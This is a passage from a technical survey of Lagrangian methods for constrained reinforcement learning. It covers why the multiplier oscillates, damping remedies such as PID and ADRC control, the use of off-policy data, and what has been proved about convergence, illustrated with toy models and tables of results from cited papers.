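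TGPO is not a constrained method, since it has no separate task reward, limit $d$ or multiplier. The designer sets the weights of the reward terms by hand. TGPO also excludes "or" and "always eventually", so it cannot handle either of Ikemoto and Ushio's formulas. Meng and colleagues suggest that such rules could be represented with extra time variables, one for each moment at which the inner condition must hold. The two-region patrol would then need about 1,800 time variables, while their tests used at most five. For constrained learning, TGPO offers a way to produce early successes, which could replace pre-training before a multiplier starts to act.

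### Data from older policies

An off-policy method's replay buffer is especially valuable when successes are rare, but its records come from policies the agent no longer follows.

A stored step is still a correct record of how the environment responded to an action, and the critic's target uses the current policy's choice of next action rather than the stored one. Coverage is the problem, because the critic is accurate for states and actions that earlier policies tried often but has to extrapolate elsewhere. The underestimates described earlier, which attract the actor, can therefore persist for unfamiliar actions because there may be no records to correct them.

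Past violation rates go out of date as the policy changes. Suppose the buffer holds 80 episodes from a policy that broke the rule in 30% of runs and 20 from its successor, which breaks it in 5%. The stored average is 25%, so with a limit of 10%, a multiplier based on this average would keep rising even though the current policy complies. Ikemoto and Ushio avoid this by averaging the critic's estimate over starting states, whose distribution does not depend on the policy, but the critic's estimate can still be wrong.

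Hogewind and colleagues found that, in tasks where the agent sees only camera images, updating $\lambda$ from the critic's estimates at replayed states prevented the agent from learning any safe policy. The techniques from TD3 did not fix the problem, so they used the costs of new episodes instead. They attribute the failure to the combination of old data, incomplete observations and one-step critic targets.

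Another remedy is the safety margin that Wu and colleagues derive from several cost critics. When they removed only the margin, violations increased significantly, and the final policy no longer met the limit in two button-pressing tasks. They also tested the full algorithm on an advertising platform where the bidding policy could change only once a week, so the algorithm had to learn from large amounts of data collected by fixed policies. The constraint concerned advertisers' return on investment, and the objective was to maximise their total payments. In the fourth week, the violation rate was 17.3%, compared with 19.5% to 23.1% for four other methods, and total payments were more than twice the next highest.

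In offline learning, the agent cannot collect new data, so it cannot check a doubtful estimate by trying the action. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) uses a similar margin in this setting and notes that the margin narrows the set of policies that count as safe.

*SGPC* (Liu, Zhang and Cong, 2026) instead uses recent episodes to correct the critic. It looks for a safer action near the one the actor proposes and trains the actor towards it. It judges safety using the critic's cost estimates, all shifted by the difference between the average discounted cost of the recent episodes and the critic's average estimate over replayed states. If the critic predicts 18 on average and the episodes cost 22, every estimate rises by 4.

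This correction can introduce errors because the two averages measure different things. In the earlier example where 18% of runs break a rule halfway through, a perfect critic's estimates average 0.09 over all states, while the average over episodes is 0.18. The method would add 0.09 to every estimate, making correct estimates wrong. Liu and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and call the correction a heuristic. They also leave it out of the multiplier update, which uses the critic's raw estimate for the safer nearby action, not the action the agent takes. The multiplier can therefore fall while the agent's behaviour exceeds the limit.

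The SGPC experiments show how uneven ordinary off-policy training can be. On a running robot with a speed limit and a cost limit of 25 per episode, SAC with a standard multiplier had a mean cost of 195 and a standard deviation of 389. One would get almost exactly these figures if four of the five trained policies had no cost and the fifth broke the speed limit on nearly all of its 1,000 steps. SGPC's mean cost was 0 on this task and below the limit on all eight tasks. The three ablation tests removed other parts of the method but kept the critic correction, so its contribution to this improvement is unknown.

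## Why the multiplier oscillates and how it is steadied

Even with exact cost measurements, the multiplier can keep swinging around the right value without settling on it. The reason lies in the basic update. Apart from the floor at zero, it keeps a running total of past violations:

$$\lambda_k=\lambda_0+\eta\sum_{i<k}\big(J_C(\pi_i)-d\big).$$

The multiplier accumulates the difference between the cost and the limit, which engineers call integral control. It grows while the cost is above the limit and shrinks only while the cost is below it. It therefore peaks when the cost has just come back down to the limit and the extra penalty is no longer needed.

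### The smallest model

The stop-sign car is enough to show the effect. Let $x$ be the share of runs in which the car rolls through, so $J_C=x$. Reward rises with $x$ at a slope of $r=5$, the extra reward for rolling through. The limit is again $d=0.1$, and the Lagrangian is $rx-\lambda(x-d)$ plus a constant. With a policy step size $\kappa$, each batch changes both numbers, starting from their old values:

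$$x\leftarrow x+\kappa\,(r-\lambda),\qquad \lambda\leftarrow\lambda+\eta\,(x-d).$$

Both stop changing only at the solution, $x=0.1$ and $\lambda=5$. Suppose that $\kappa=0.001$ and $\eta=10$, and that training starts with the right multiplier but a violation rate of 0.13. If the two numbers changed continuously, they would go through this cycle:

1. The rate is above the limit, so $\lambda$ rises above 5 and the rate starts to fall.
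2. After about 16 batches the rate is back at 0.1, but $\lambda$ has reached 8. The rate keeps falling.
3. After 31 batches $\lambda$ is back at 5, but the rate is down to 0.07, so $\lambda$ keeps falling.
4. After 47 batches the rate is at 0.1 again, but $\lambda$ is only 2. The rate climbs back to 0.13, which it reaches after 63 batches.

The cycle then repeats forever, because the quantity $\eta(x-d)^2+\kappa(\lambda-r)^2$ never changes. With suitable scaling of the axes, the pair $(x,\lambda)$ moves in a circle around the solution. The average violation rate over a cycle is exactly 0.1, but the policy exceeds the limit for half of each cycle, and training may end at any point in it. The multiplier peaks a quarter of a cycle after the cost does. Stooke and colleagues observed the same lag when they trained a simulated four-legged robot.

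The circle grows when the steps are finite. Each batch multiplies the distance from the solution by $\sqrt{1+\kappa\eta}\approx1.005$, so the distance grows by 37% per lap. After two laps the multiplier would swing by 5.6 in each direction, enough to reach the floor at zero, which then limits the swings but does not end them.

The swing grows because the policy responds to a multiplier that is one batch behind and does not yet include the latest costs. PPO-LTL's order of updates has this lag. With OmniSafe's order, the swing in this model neither grows nor shrinks. Longer delays make it grow much faster, by more than fourfold per cycle if the costs in the multiplier update are four batches older than in the calculation above.

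### Damping with the current violation

Suppose the multiplier is the running total plus a term proportional to the current violation, $K_P(x-d)$. With $K_P=100$, a violation rate of 0.13 adds 3 to $\lambda$ at once, so the penalty reaches 8 immediately instead of after 16 batches. The extra penalty also disappears as the rate returns to the limit, so it doesn't push the rate further down. In continuous time the violation $u=x-d$ obeys

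$$\ddot u+\kappa K_P\,\dot u+\kappa\eta\,u=0,$$

the equation of a weight on a spring, with friction $\kappa K_P$. Without the new term there is no friction. If the new term uses the latest batch and the running total still lags by one batch, the swing changes as follows:

| $K_P$ | Size of the swing after one lap |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.37 times as large |
| 10 | Unchanged |
| 20 | 0.73 times as large |
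| 100 | 0.04 times as large |
| 200 | No oscillation |

Real problems can damp the oscillation on their own. Stooke and colleagues build on a 1988 analysis by Platt and Barr, in which the damping comes from the matrix $A=\lambda\nabla^2J_C-\nabla^2J_R$, the curvature of the penalised objective. The oscillation dies out if $A$ is positive definite. The stop-sign model has no curvature because its reward and cost are both linear. The earlier model, in which the car chooses its speed, has a curvature of $2\lambda$, so its oscillation dies out without help. For a neural network, nobody can guarantee that $A$ is positive definite. The proportional term adds $K_P\nabla J_C\nabla J_C^{\top}$ to $A$, which can never reduce the damping.

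### PID control

Proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control combines the running total, the proportional term and a term for the latest change. In Stooke and colleagues' version,

$$\lambda=\max\{0,\;K_P\Delta+K_I I+K_D\,\partial\},$$

where $\Delta=\hat J_C-d$, the total $I$ adds up $\Delta$ but never falls below zero, and $\partial$ is the rise in cost since an earlier measurement, or zero if the cost fell. With $K_P=K_D=0$ this is close to the basic update, with $K_I$ as its step size. The total has to stay, because the proportional term vanishes at the limit and could not hold $\lambda$ at 5 there.

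The derivative term raises the penalty while the cost is still below the limit but climbing. In the stop-sign model, it would slow the cycle without damping it. It was more useful in the experiments, where it removed an overshoot that remained even with proportional control on a button-pressing task with a cost limit of 200.

In the same task, with each of four cost limits between 50 and 200, the basic update made costs swing around the limit, and proportional control with $K_P=1$ damped the swings. In a navigation task, a faster basic update also made the swings shorter and smaller, but it again lowered reward. The model also predicts shorter cycles, since their length is $2\pi/\sqrt{\kappa\eta}$. Across four tasks, adding proportional control lowered the total excess cost during training for all but the fastest settings of $K_I$. Each setting had four runs, and the evidence is mostly learning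 curves.

PID control needs no model of the task, but it requires choosing three gains and having cost measurements that are not too noisy. Stooke and colleagues smoothed the proportional signal by giving 95% of the weight to its previous value. They do not prove that the full method converges.

Their costs came from contact with hazards. Tests of the other remedies below also used ordinary costs, such as costs for touching an obstacle or moving too fast, and none used a cost from a temporal formula.

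### Smaller policy steps when the multiplier is large

*Adaptive Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Onyejizu et al., 2024) changes the policy's learning rate instead. A large $\lambda$ makes the combined objective steeper, so a learning rate that suits a small $\lambda$ can cause overshooting when $\lambda$ is large. In a task where a simulated car has to drive fast, a rate of 0.0006 worked better than 0.0003 with $\lambda$ fixed at 1, but 0.0003 worked better with $\lambda$ fixed at 5.

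They derive two rules, which in practical form are

$$\frac{H_1}{\lambda+H_2}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{H_1'}{(\lambda+H_2')^2}.$$

With their settings, the first rule lowers the rate from 0.00033 at $\lambda=0$ to 0.00013 at $\lambda=5$. This resembles the division by $1+\lambda$ described earlier. The derivation assumes that the Lagrangian has a single, strongly curved optimum for each $\lambda$. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is generally false in reinforcement learning.

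Smaller steps do not damp the oscillation. In the stop-sign model, trajectories still form closed loops in continuous time when $\kappa$ depends on $\lambda$, so the tested version of the method also uses a PID multiplier.

The most detailed test multiplied each rule's $H_1$, and a constant learning rate, by eight factors from 0.2 to 4, with five runs each and a cost limit of 10:

| Learning rate | Mean return (spread across factors) | Mean cost | Factors with mean cost above 10 |
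|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 514 (41) | 9.0 | 3 of 8 |
| First rule | 529 (16) | 11.0 | 4 of 8 |
| Second rule | 531 (15) | 9.9 | 3 of 8 |

Adaptive rates made the return less sensitive to tuning, mainly because learning was slow at the smallest constant rate. They did not keep the cost within the limit more often than constant rates did.

### Active disturbance rejection

Active disturbance rejection control (ADRC) is an engineering method for controlling systems whose behaviour is poorly understood. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, apply it to the multiplier. They treat everything other than $\lambda$ that affects the cost, including reward learning and noise, as a single disturbance. An observer continually estimates this disturbance from recent costs, and the multiplier changes to cancel it. They also replace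 the fixed limit $d$ with a target $d_t$ that equals the current cost when training begins and tightens smoothly towards $d$.

Written out with the error $e=\hat J_C-d_t$, the rule becomes

$$\lambda=(k_1+\omega k_2)\,e+(k_2+\omega)\,\dot e+\omega k_1\!\int\! e\,dt-\ddot d_t,$$

where $k_1$ and $k_2$ are gains and $\omega$ is the observer's speed. With a fixed target and a fixed $\omega$, this is simply PID control. The new elements are the moving target and a procedure that sets $\omega$ from the measured costs.

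The theory assumes that the multiplier directly changes the acceleration of the cost and that the disturbance changes at a bounded rate. The long-run error is then at most proportional to that bound divided by $\omega$. This guarantee applies to the simplified model of the cost and does not ensure that any particular episode is safe.

The experiments covered 12 robot-task combinations and four learning algorithms, with five seeds and a cost limit of 25. The largest reported reductions were 74% in the violation rate, 89% in the size of violations and 67% in average cost. The violation rate is the share of training episodes whose cost exceeds 25. It can be near one half even for a policy whose mean cost meets the limit.

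The gains varied widely. When PPO was used to train a racing car to reach a goal, the violation rate was 81% with the basic update, 72% with PID and 47% with ADRC. ADRC's average cost was 30, still above the limit. With TD3 in the racing car's button task, ADRC's violation rate was 84%, worse than the basic update's 72%. In another button task, about 99% or more of episodes broke the limit with DDPG or TD3, regardless of the multiplier rule. For three of the algorithms, the paper prints the same figures under two different tasks, and for two of those algorithms it swaps the basic and PID rows, so the comparisons on those tasks are unreliable.

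Some of ADRC's improvement comes from keeping the average cost well below the limit. In a speed-limited hopping task with the algorithm TRPO, a relative of PPO, ADRC had a violation rate of 1%, compared with 39% for PID. However, its average cost was 12, less than half the limit, and its reward was 1,081, compared with 1,448 for PID. In an ablation on the racing-car goal task, the violation rate was 33% for the full method, 54% without the adapted $\omega$ and 65% without the moving target. The moving target may therefore matter more than the observer, and designers could add it to any multiplier update.

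### A fresh multiplier for every batch

Another way to avoid the running total is to compute $\lambda$ anew from each batch. Doing this exactly with the ordinary Lagrangian would be useless. For a fixed policy, the minimising multiplier is zero if the policy is below the constraint limit and as large as possible if it is above, so the penalty would switch fully on and off.

Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, replace the switch with a smooth response. Between zero and its cap, the multiplier satisfies

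$$\lambda=\beta\,\big(\hat J_C+m(\lambda)-d\big),$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the response and $m(\lambda)$ is a second average of the cost that gives more weight to runs with a high penalised return. A short numerical search finds $\lambda$, so the method has no multiplier learning rate. Because it adds the two averages, the penalty can start before the cost reaches the limit.

The drawback is that $\beta$ has to match the best multiplier, which is unknown. For the stop-sign car, rolling through and stopping are equally good only at $\lambda=5$. At that value all runs get equal weight, so $m=x$ and the balance point satisfies $5=\beta(2x-0.1)$. The car settles at the limit, $x=0.1$, with $\beta=50$, at 0.15 with $\beta=25$, and at 0.075 with $\beta=100$. A running total would correct such an error, but this method doesn't keep one.

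Yu and colleagues proved convergence for policies stored in tables and trained with an entropy bonus. The proof requires a "small gain", meaning that the policy's sensitivity to $\lambda$ times the multiplier's sensitivity to the policy must be below 1. In neural-network tests on HASARD, a benchmark with a first-person view, the PPO version earned more reward than a human baseline while staying within the cost budget in 6 of 18 settings. These results measure final performance, so they provide little evidence about oscillation.

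### A separate multiplier for each state

A policy can meet a limit on average cost and still be unsafe in particular states. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) therefore limits the future cost from every starting state and trains a network to output a multiplier $\lambda(s)$ for each state.

A network makes oscillation worse in two ways. Raising the penalty in a dangerous state also raises it in similar safe states. And as the policy moves elsewhere, the network can lose the penalties it learned for states that are still dangerous. The method, ALaM, has two remedies. The first is an augmented Lagrangian, which adds a penalty on the squared violation with weight $\rho$. In the stop-sign model, the penalty $\tfrac{\rho}{2}(x-d)^2$ has exactly the same effect on the policy as a proportional term with $K_P=\rho$.

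The second remedy changes how the network learns. Gradient ascent on its parameters can change its outputs by quite different amounts from those the multiplier update calls for. ALaM instead calculates the desired output,

$$\lambda_{\text{target}}(s)=\max\{0,\;\lambda(s)+\rho\,(V_C(s)-d)\},$$

and trains the network towards it by ordinary regression, in several small steps after every 200 policy updates.

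The convergence proof assumes that reward is concave and cost convex in the policy, that the networks can represent every function exactly, and that each policy update finds the best policy. It also assumes that the cost limit is zero and that a best multiplier exists. The car that chooses its speed has a concave reward and a convex cost, but at a limit of zero no finite multiplier solves its problem. The experiments instead use a limit of 0.1 on the discounted cost.

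On eight tasks with five seeds each, ALaM combined with SAC had the best overall balance of return and cost. PID control reduced the oscillations of SAC with a single multiplier but often lowered its reward. Replacing regression with gradient ascent made ALaM less stable. The paper gives these results as curves and a normalised chart, without a table of final values.

### Fixed, gradient and PI multipliers compared

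Researchers usually test a new multiplier rule at one cost limit per task. Spoor and colleagues tested more widely, using PPO on eight tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym. In four tasks, a small robot moves in a plane and must circle, reach goals, press buttons or push a box. In the other four, a simulated body runs or hops under a speed limit.

Besides training with the 25 fixed multipliers described earlier, they chose two cost limits for each task, 10 and 25 for navigation and 25 and 400 for speed. At each limit they compared the best fixed multiplier with the basic gradient update and with a PI update, which is PID without the derivative term. With 10 seeds per setting, this made $8\times(25+3\times2)\times10=2{,}480$ runs of 35 million steps each. The best fixed multiplier ranged from 0.07 to 7.95 across tasks and limits.

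Each cell below gives the mean return and then the mean cost over the last 5% of training, for six of the 16 combinations of task and limit:

| Task and limit | Fixed | Gradient | PI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, 10 | 5.8 / 8.5 | 6.6 / 9.1 | 22.3 / 27.5 |
| Goal, 25 | 23.8 / 25.5 | 22.8 / 25.5 | 24.7 / 30.8 |
| Push, 25 | 5.0 / 28.1 | 4.4 / 25.4 | 5.5 / 20.4 |
| Hopper, 25 | 1,292 / 6.3 | 1,683 / 24.5 | 1,444 / 26.6 |
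| HalfCheetah, 400 | 4,089 / 284 | 2,940 / 315 | 3,366 / 387 |
| Ant, 400 | 4,023 / 506 | 2,727 / 323 | 2,204 / 377 |

Of the 48 mean costs, 18 exceed the limit: 7 with the fixed multiplier, 4 with the gradient update and 7 with PI. Some of the excesses are tiny, such as 25.5 against a limit of 25, but others are larger. Among the methods within the limit, the gradient update had the highest return in seven combinations, PI in six and the fixed multiplier in two. In the goal task with a limit of 25, all three exceeded it.

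Individual runs varied even more. With the fixed multiplier in the HalfCheetah task, the mean cost was 284 and the standard deviation was 428, so some runs must have been far over the limit of 400. Spoor and colleagues ask whether practitioners should train with a stricter limit than the one they need.

The study is weak evidence against damping, because it tested only one PI setting, with $K_P=K_I=0.0001$. Stooke and colleagues' main tests used a $K_P$ of 0.25 or 1. In the goal task with a limit of 10, the PI agents ended 17.5 over the limit. At that excess, the proportional term adds only 0.00175 to $\lambda$, while the best fixed multiplier was 4.67. The running total would raise $\lambda$ by only about 3 over all 1,750 updates at the same excess, so training may have ended before $\lambda$ grew large enough.

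### What a temporal formula would probably change

Without direct tests, we can only infer from the mechanism how a temporal rule affects these methods. Suppose again that an episode has a cost of 1 if it breaks the rule and 0 otherwise, with a limit of 0.1 and 20 episodes per batch.

Damping would be harder, because the proportional term also amplifies noise. With the standard error of 0.067 calculated earlier and $K_P=100$, noise alone would shift $\lambda$ by about 6.7 from one batch to the next, more than the correct multiplier of 5. Stooke and colleagues' 95% smoothing would reduce this shift to about 1.1. But it would also delay and weaken the signal, so with a cycle length of 63 batches, the proportional term would provide only about 23% of the damping it would provide without smoothing.

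Averaging the rate used for the running total has a similar drawback. Using the last 180 episodes would cut the standard error to 0.022, but the measurements would be four batches older on average. In the model, the swings would then grow about fourfold per lap instead of by 37%. Ordinary hazard costs are easier to control in this respect because one episode can contain dozens of contacts, which gives a finer measurement than a single yes or no.

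Temporal rules can also delay the policy's response. If the agent breaks the rule only when it misses a deadline at the end of a run, the cost critic must learn which much earlier action caused the violation. Until it does, raising the multiplier has little effect on that action, and the running total keeps growing.

A small limit makes the resulting overshoot slow to undo. With $\eta=10$, $\lambda$ falls by at most 1 per batch, so the earlier rise to $\lambda=90$ over ten batches of failure would take 90 batches of perfect compliance to reverse. An ordinary cost with a limit of 25 gives more balanced updates, because an average cost of 50 raises $\lambda$ as fast as a cost of 0 lowers it. Capping $\lambda$, or pre-training with the multiplier held fixed, would address this problem more directly than a proportional term.

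The same noise would affect the newer methods. ADRC's theoretical allowance for measurement error is 0.5 for 500 updates at 95% confidence, five times the limit of 0.1. A multiplier computed from each batch alone would drop to zero after any batch without a violation, and 12% of batches would have none when the true violation rate is 0.1.

With a temporal rule, a multiplier network's input could include the automaton state, which might help. The penalty could then be high for a car approaching the junction without having stopped, and low for one that has stopped. But a car that has learned to stop rarely enters the junction without stopping, so the network would have few examples of that case to train on and could lose the penalty it had learned for it.

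## What has been proved about convergence

Most of the evidence for damping the multiplier comes from experiments, and the proofs cover simpler algorithms. The weakest proofs show only that training eventually converges. Others show that the average of all policies produced during training performs well and stays close to the constraint limit. The strongest apply to the last iterate, which is the final policy and the one people normally use.

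### Three speeds of learning

*An actor-critic algorithm for constrained markov decision processes* (Borkar, 2005) introduced the first actor-critic algorithm for CMDPs with long-run average costs. Its proof is asymptotic and covers policies and values stored in tables. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor, 2018) extended the approach to parameterized policies, such as neural networks.

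Both proofs let the critic learn fastest, the actor more slowly and the multiplier slowest. In Tessler and colleagues' version, the step sizes $\eta_k$ must satisfy

$$\sum_k\eta_k=\infty,\qquad \sum_k\eta_k^2<\infty,\qquad \frac{\eta_k^{\lambda}}{\eta_k^{\text{actor}}}\to0,$$

and the actor's steps must likewise become negligible next to the critic's. Steps of $k^{-0.6}$ for the critic, $k^{-0.8}$ for the actor and $k^{-1}$ for the multiplier would do. The first condition lets each quantity travel as far as it needs to, and the second makes the noise average out. The separation of speeds then splits the problem into three easier ones:

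1. The critic changes so fast that the policy and $\lambda$ are practically constant for it, so it converges to the values of the current policy.
2. The actor has an accurate critic and a practically constant $\lambda$, so it climbs to a maximum of the Lagrangian.
3. The multiplier always meets a policy that has already adapted to it. By the envelope theorem of economics, which Borkar's analysis uses, the slope of $g(\lambda)=\max_\pi L(\pi,\lambda)$ is then simply $d-J_C$ for the adapted policy. The ordinary multiplier update is therefore gradient descent on $g$.

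With a parametrised policy, the second step may end at a local maximum, so Tessler and colleagues proved convergence only to a local saddle point, where no small change to the policy alone raises the Lagrangian and no small change to the multiplier alone lowers it. They conclude that this point meets the limit by assuming that every local minimum of $J_C$ does.

Temporal rules can easily break this assumption. Suppose a robot has to visit yellow and then red, each failed run costs 1, and its deterministic actor makes it stand still. The robot still fails every run after any small change to the actor's parameters, so standing still is a local minimum of the cost, with $J_C=1$. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that without the assumption, training may settle on a policy that exceeds the limit, however high the cap on $\lambda$.

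Their algorithm also trains its critic on a discounted cost but updates $\lambda$ from the measured original cost, so it can limit quantities such as the probability of a crash. However, the proof then holds only if every local minimum of the discounted cost meets the original limit. This condition may fail, because a policy that delays a violation as long as possible could be a local minimum and still break the rule in every run.

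The proofs also require the multiplier $\lambda$ to stay bounded. This rules out the example of the car that chooses its speed under a limit of zero, where $\lambda$ grows without bound, roughly as the cube root of training time. In addition, the general theorem behind such proofs requires the policy the actor converges to at a fixed $\lambda$ to change smoothly as $\lambda$ changes. The two-route problem fails this condition because the policy jumps from always risky to always safe at $\lambda=13.33$.

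Convergence can be extremely slow even when every condition holds. Suppose the limit on violations is 10% of runs, but the stop-sign car breaks its rule in 30% of runs until $\lambda$ reaches 5. If $\lambda$ starts at zero and the step sizes are $1/k$, $\lambda$ is only 2.9 after a million updates and needs about 40 billion updates to reach 5.

Tessler and colleagues' experiments did not follow the theorem's schedule. In six robot tasks, the critic's learning rate was half the actor's, although the proof assumes the critic learns faster. The multiplier's learning rate fell by at most 0.1% over the million training steps. The limit on average motor torque was 25%, and the final values ranged from 15.2% to 26.7%, three of them slightly above the limit. The theorem does not explain why the method worked as well as it did.

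Panda and Bhatnagar (2023) later proved a rate of convergence in *Finite-Time Analysis of Three-Timescale Constrained Actor-Critic*. About $\epsilon^{-2.5}$ samples are enough to bring the squared gradient of the Lagrangian down to $\epsilon$, so halving $\epsilon$ requires about 5.7 times as many. They found the same exponent in earlier work on actor-critic methods without constraints, so the Lagrange multiplier does not worsen the rate. The proof assumes a critic that is linear in fixed features, and a small gradient can also occur at a poor local solution.

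Zeng, Doan and Romberg (2021) proved in *Finite-Time Complexity of Online Primal-Dual Natural Actor-Critic Algorithm* that, for policies stored in tables, the algorithm converges to the global optimum from a single long trajectory. Panda and Bhatnagar give the algorithm's sample requirement as $\epsilon^{-6}$, so halving the error takes 64 times as much data.

### Guarantees for an average of policies

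A guarantee on average cost needs surprisingly little. The floor at zero can only raise $\lambda$, so each update satisfies $\lambda_{k+1}\ge\lambda_k+\eta\,(J_C(\pi_k)-d)$ as long as no cap interferes. Adding up $T$ updates gives

$$\frac1T\sum_{k=0}^{T-1}\big(J_C(\pi_k)-d\big)\;\le\;\frac{\lambda_T-\lambda_0}{\eta\,T}.$$

If $\lambda$ starts at zero and never exceeds 15, with $\eta=10$, the average cost after 500 batches is at most 0.003 above the limit. This argument does not assume that any individual policy is good. The corresponding guarantee for reward is harder to obtain because the actor has to find a nearly optimal policy for each multiplier.

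If the two-route robot's actor always finds the best route for the current multiplier, it alternates between the routes, choosing the risky one once for every two times it chooses the safe one. The average of these policies is optimal, but the final policy takes either the risky route, which exceeds the limit, or the safe route, which gives up reward.

To use the guarantee, the designer must store the policies and draw one at random, as in Buckley and colleagues' method. Wei, Li and Yang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs*, study the same kind of mixture for long-run averages. Their method draws one policy at the start and follows it forever. If each robot in a delivery fleet drew its policy this way, the fleet would meet the limit on average, but a third of the robots would take the risky route on every trip.

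An optimal mixture needs at most two policies, but the algorithm does not know in advance which two. Wei and colleagues' settings require up to about 4 trillion rounds for a reward error of 0.1, a slack of 0.1 and exact compliance. Many rounds would produce the same policy, so fewer policies would need to be stored, but the number of rounds shows how far these methods are from neural-network training.

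Their more useful result is that the number of samples needed depends on whether small violations are acceptable. If they are, the number has no strong dependence on the slack. If the final mixture must obey the limit exactly, the number grows with the inverse square of the slack, as in Buckley and colleagues' bound. Wei and colleagues proved a matching lower bound, so a better algorithm cannot avoid this growth in general. The algorithm draws its samples from a simulator that it can start in any state, so it does not need to explore.

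### Violations that cancel and violations that add up

An average over policies lets cautious episodes pay for reckless ones. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs*, distinguish two totals over $K$ episodes. In terms of costs, they are

$$\text{soft}=\max\Big\{0,\sum_{k=1}^K\big(J_C(\pi_k)-d\big)\Big\},\qquad \text{hard}=\sum_{k=1}^K\max\big\{0,\,J_C(\pi_k)-d\big\}.$$

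Suppose the policies alternate between violation rates of 0 and 0.2, with a limit of 0.1. After 1,000 episodes, the soft violation is 0 and the hard violation is 50. The hard violation keeps growing in proportion to the number of episodes, while the soft violation stays near zero. In the stop-sign cycle, where the rate swings between 0.07 and 0.13, the hard violation grows by about 0.01 per batch while the swings continue. If the hard violation grows slowly, however, the soft violation is guaranteed to grow slowly too.

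Zhou and colleagues give an algorithm for each measure, in environments where a small set of unknown features determines the transitions. The policies that the algorithms recommend have total soft and hard violations of order $\sqrt K$, so the violation per episode shrinks towards zero. But the agent must also try random actions to learn the features. When Zhou and colleagues include the violations from this exploration, the soft total grows as $K^{3/4}$ and the hard total as $K^{7/8}$. For $K=10{,}000$, the three rates are 100, 1,000 and about 3,200, before constant factors. Most of the violation can therefore come from exploration rather than from the recommended policies.

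Even a hard violation of zero only keeps each policy's expected cost within the limit, so individual runs may still break the rule.

### Convergence of the last iterate

Ordinary primal-dual training can circle the solution forever, so a guarantee for the final policy requires a different algorithm. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*, add two terms to the Lagrangian:

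$$L_\tau(\pi,\lambda)=J_R(\pi)-\lambda\big(J_C(\pi)-d\big)+\tau\Big(\mathcal H(\pi)+\tfrac12\lambda^2\Big).$$

The entropy $\mathcal H(\pi)$ rewards random choices, as in SAC, and makes the best policy for each multiplier unique. The $\lambda^2$ term pulls the multiplier towards zero, and the update becomes

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\{0,\;(1-\eta\tau)\lambda+\eta\,(J_C-d)\},$$

up to a cap. The running total of past violations now leaks, so old violations gradually lose their influence. In the stop-sign model with $\kappa=0.001$ and $\eta=10$, and leaving out the entropy term, the leak has this effect:

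| $\tau$ | Size of the swing after one lap | Final violation rate (limit 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.37 times as large | Does not settle |
| 0.002 | 0.73 times as large | 0.11 |
| 0.01 | 0.04 times as large | 0.15 |

The leak damps the oscillation but leaves the final policy above the limit by $\tau\lambda$, because some violation must remain to replace what leaks away. A designer who wants a rate of 0.1 with $\tau=0.01$ can train with a limit of 0.05. Ding and colleagues point out that tightening the constraint this way can make the final policy comply fully.

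The second method from Ding and colleagues is optimistic, meaning that it uses the previous gradient to anticipate the next one. In a common form of this idea, the multiplier's step includes an extra term $\eta(\Delta_k-\Delta_{k-1})$, where $\Delta_k$ is the excess cost in batch $k$. Over successive updates, these terms sum to $\eta\Delta_k$, a proportional term like the one in PID control. They proved that their optimistic method's error shrinks by a constant factor per update, which is much faster than with the leak, but the factor depends on the problem and can be arbitrarily close to 1.

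Both of these tabular guarantees require every state to have a nonzero probability of being the starting state. This is a serious obstacle for temporal rules, because every run starts with the automaton in its initial state. The robot that must visit yellow before red never starts with yellow already visited, so most states of the product MDP have a starting probability of zero. A simulator could start some runs with the automaton in a different state, but $J_C$ would then average over different runs from the ones the designer wants to limit.

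Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, removed this requirement. They start from dual descent, which finds the best policy for the current multiplier before each multiplier update, and show that a single policy step per update is enough. Their algorithm has an entropy bonus and a leaky multiplier. At the end, it freezes $\lambda$ and trains a policy for that value, which works because the entropy bonus has removed ties between policies.

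The proof tracks two errors. The first is the distance between $\lambda$ and its target, which the leak shrinks slightly each round. The second is the gap between the current policy and the best policy for the current $\lambda$. In the basic analysis, a measure of this gap shrinks by a factor of $(1+\gamma)/2$ per round, but each change in $\lambda$ widens the gap again. For $\gamma=0.99$ the factor is 0.995, so the measure takes about 140 rounds to halve if $\lambda$ stays fixed. The multiplier therefore has to change slowly enough for the policy to stay close to the best one for the current $\lambda$.

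The table gives the number of policy-gradient evaluations needed for an error of $\epsilon$ in both reward and cost, ignoring logarithms:

| Method | Evaluations | Price of ten times the accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues, with the leak | $\epsilon^{-6}$ | 1,000,000 times as many |
| Lu and colleagues, one policy step per round | $\epsilon^{-5}$ | 100,000 times |
| The same, from a well-trained initial policy | $\epsilon^{-3.5}$ | About 3,200 times |
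| Lu and colleagues, best policy found in every round | $\epsilon^{-2}$ | 100 times |

Lu and colleagues assume that a strictly feasible policy exists and, in these results, that the state table is finite and policy values are exact. The bounds also have large constants that the exponents don't show. With $\gamma=0.99$, one constraint and both added terms weighted by 0.01, their analysis of dual descent allows a multiplier step of at most about $2\times10^{-8}$. At that step size, the bound on the initial error takes about 10 billion rounds to fall by 63%. Training may be much faster than this worst case, but a designer cannot use the theorem to determine how long to train.

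The $\epsilon^{-3.5}$ rate extends to large state spaces for log-linear policies, whose action probabilities depend on a weighted sum of fixed features. The features must be good enough to keep the approximation error to the order of $\epsilon^4$, which is 0.0001 for $\epsilon=0.1$.

### The theorem for PPO-LTL

PPO-LTL has its own convergence theorem, but the proof does not establish Zhang and colleagues' interpretation that the algorithm "can stably minimize constraint violations" despite the noise and bias in PPO's updates.

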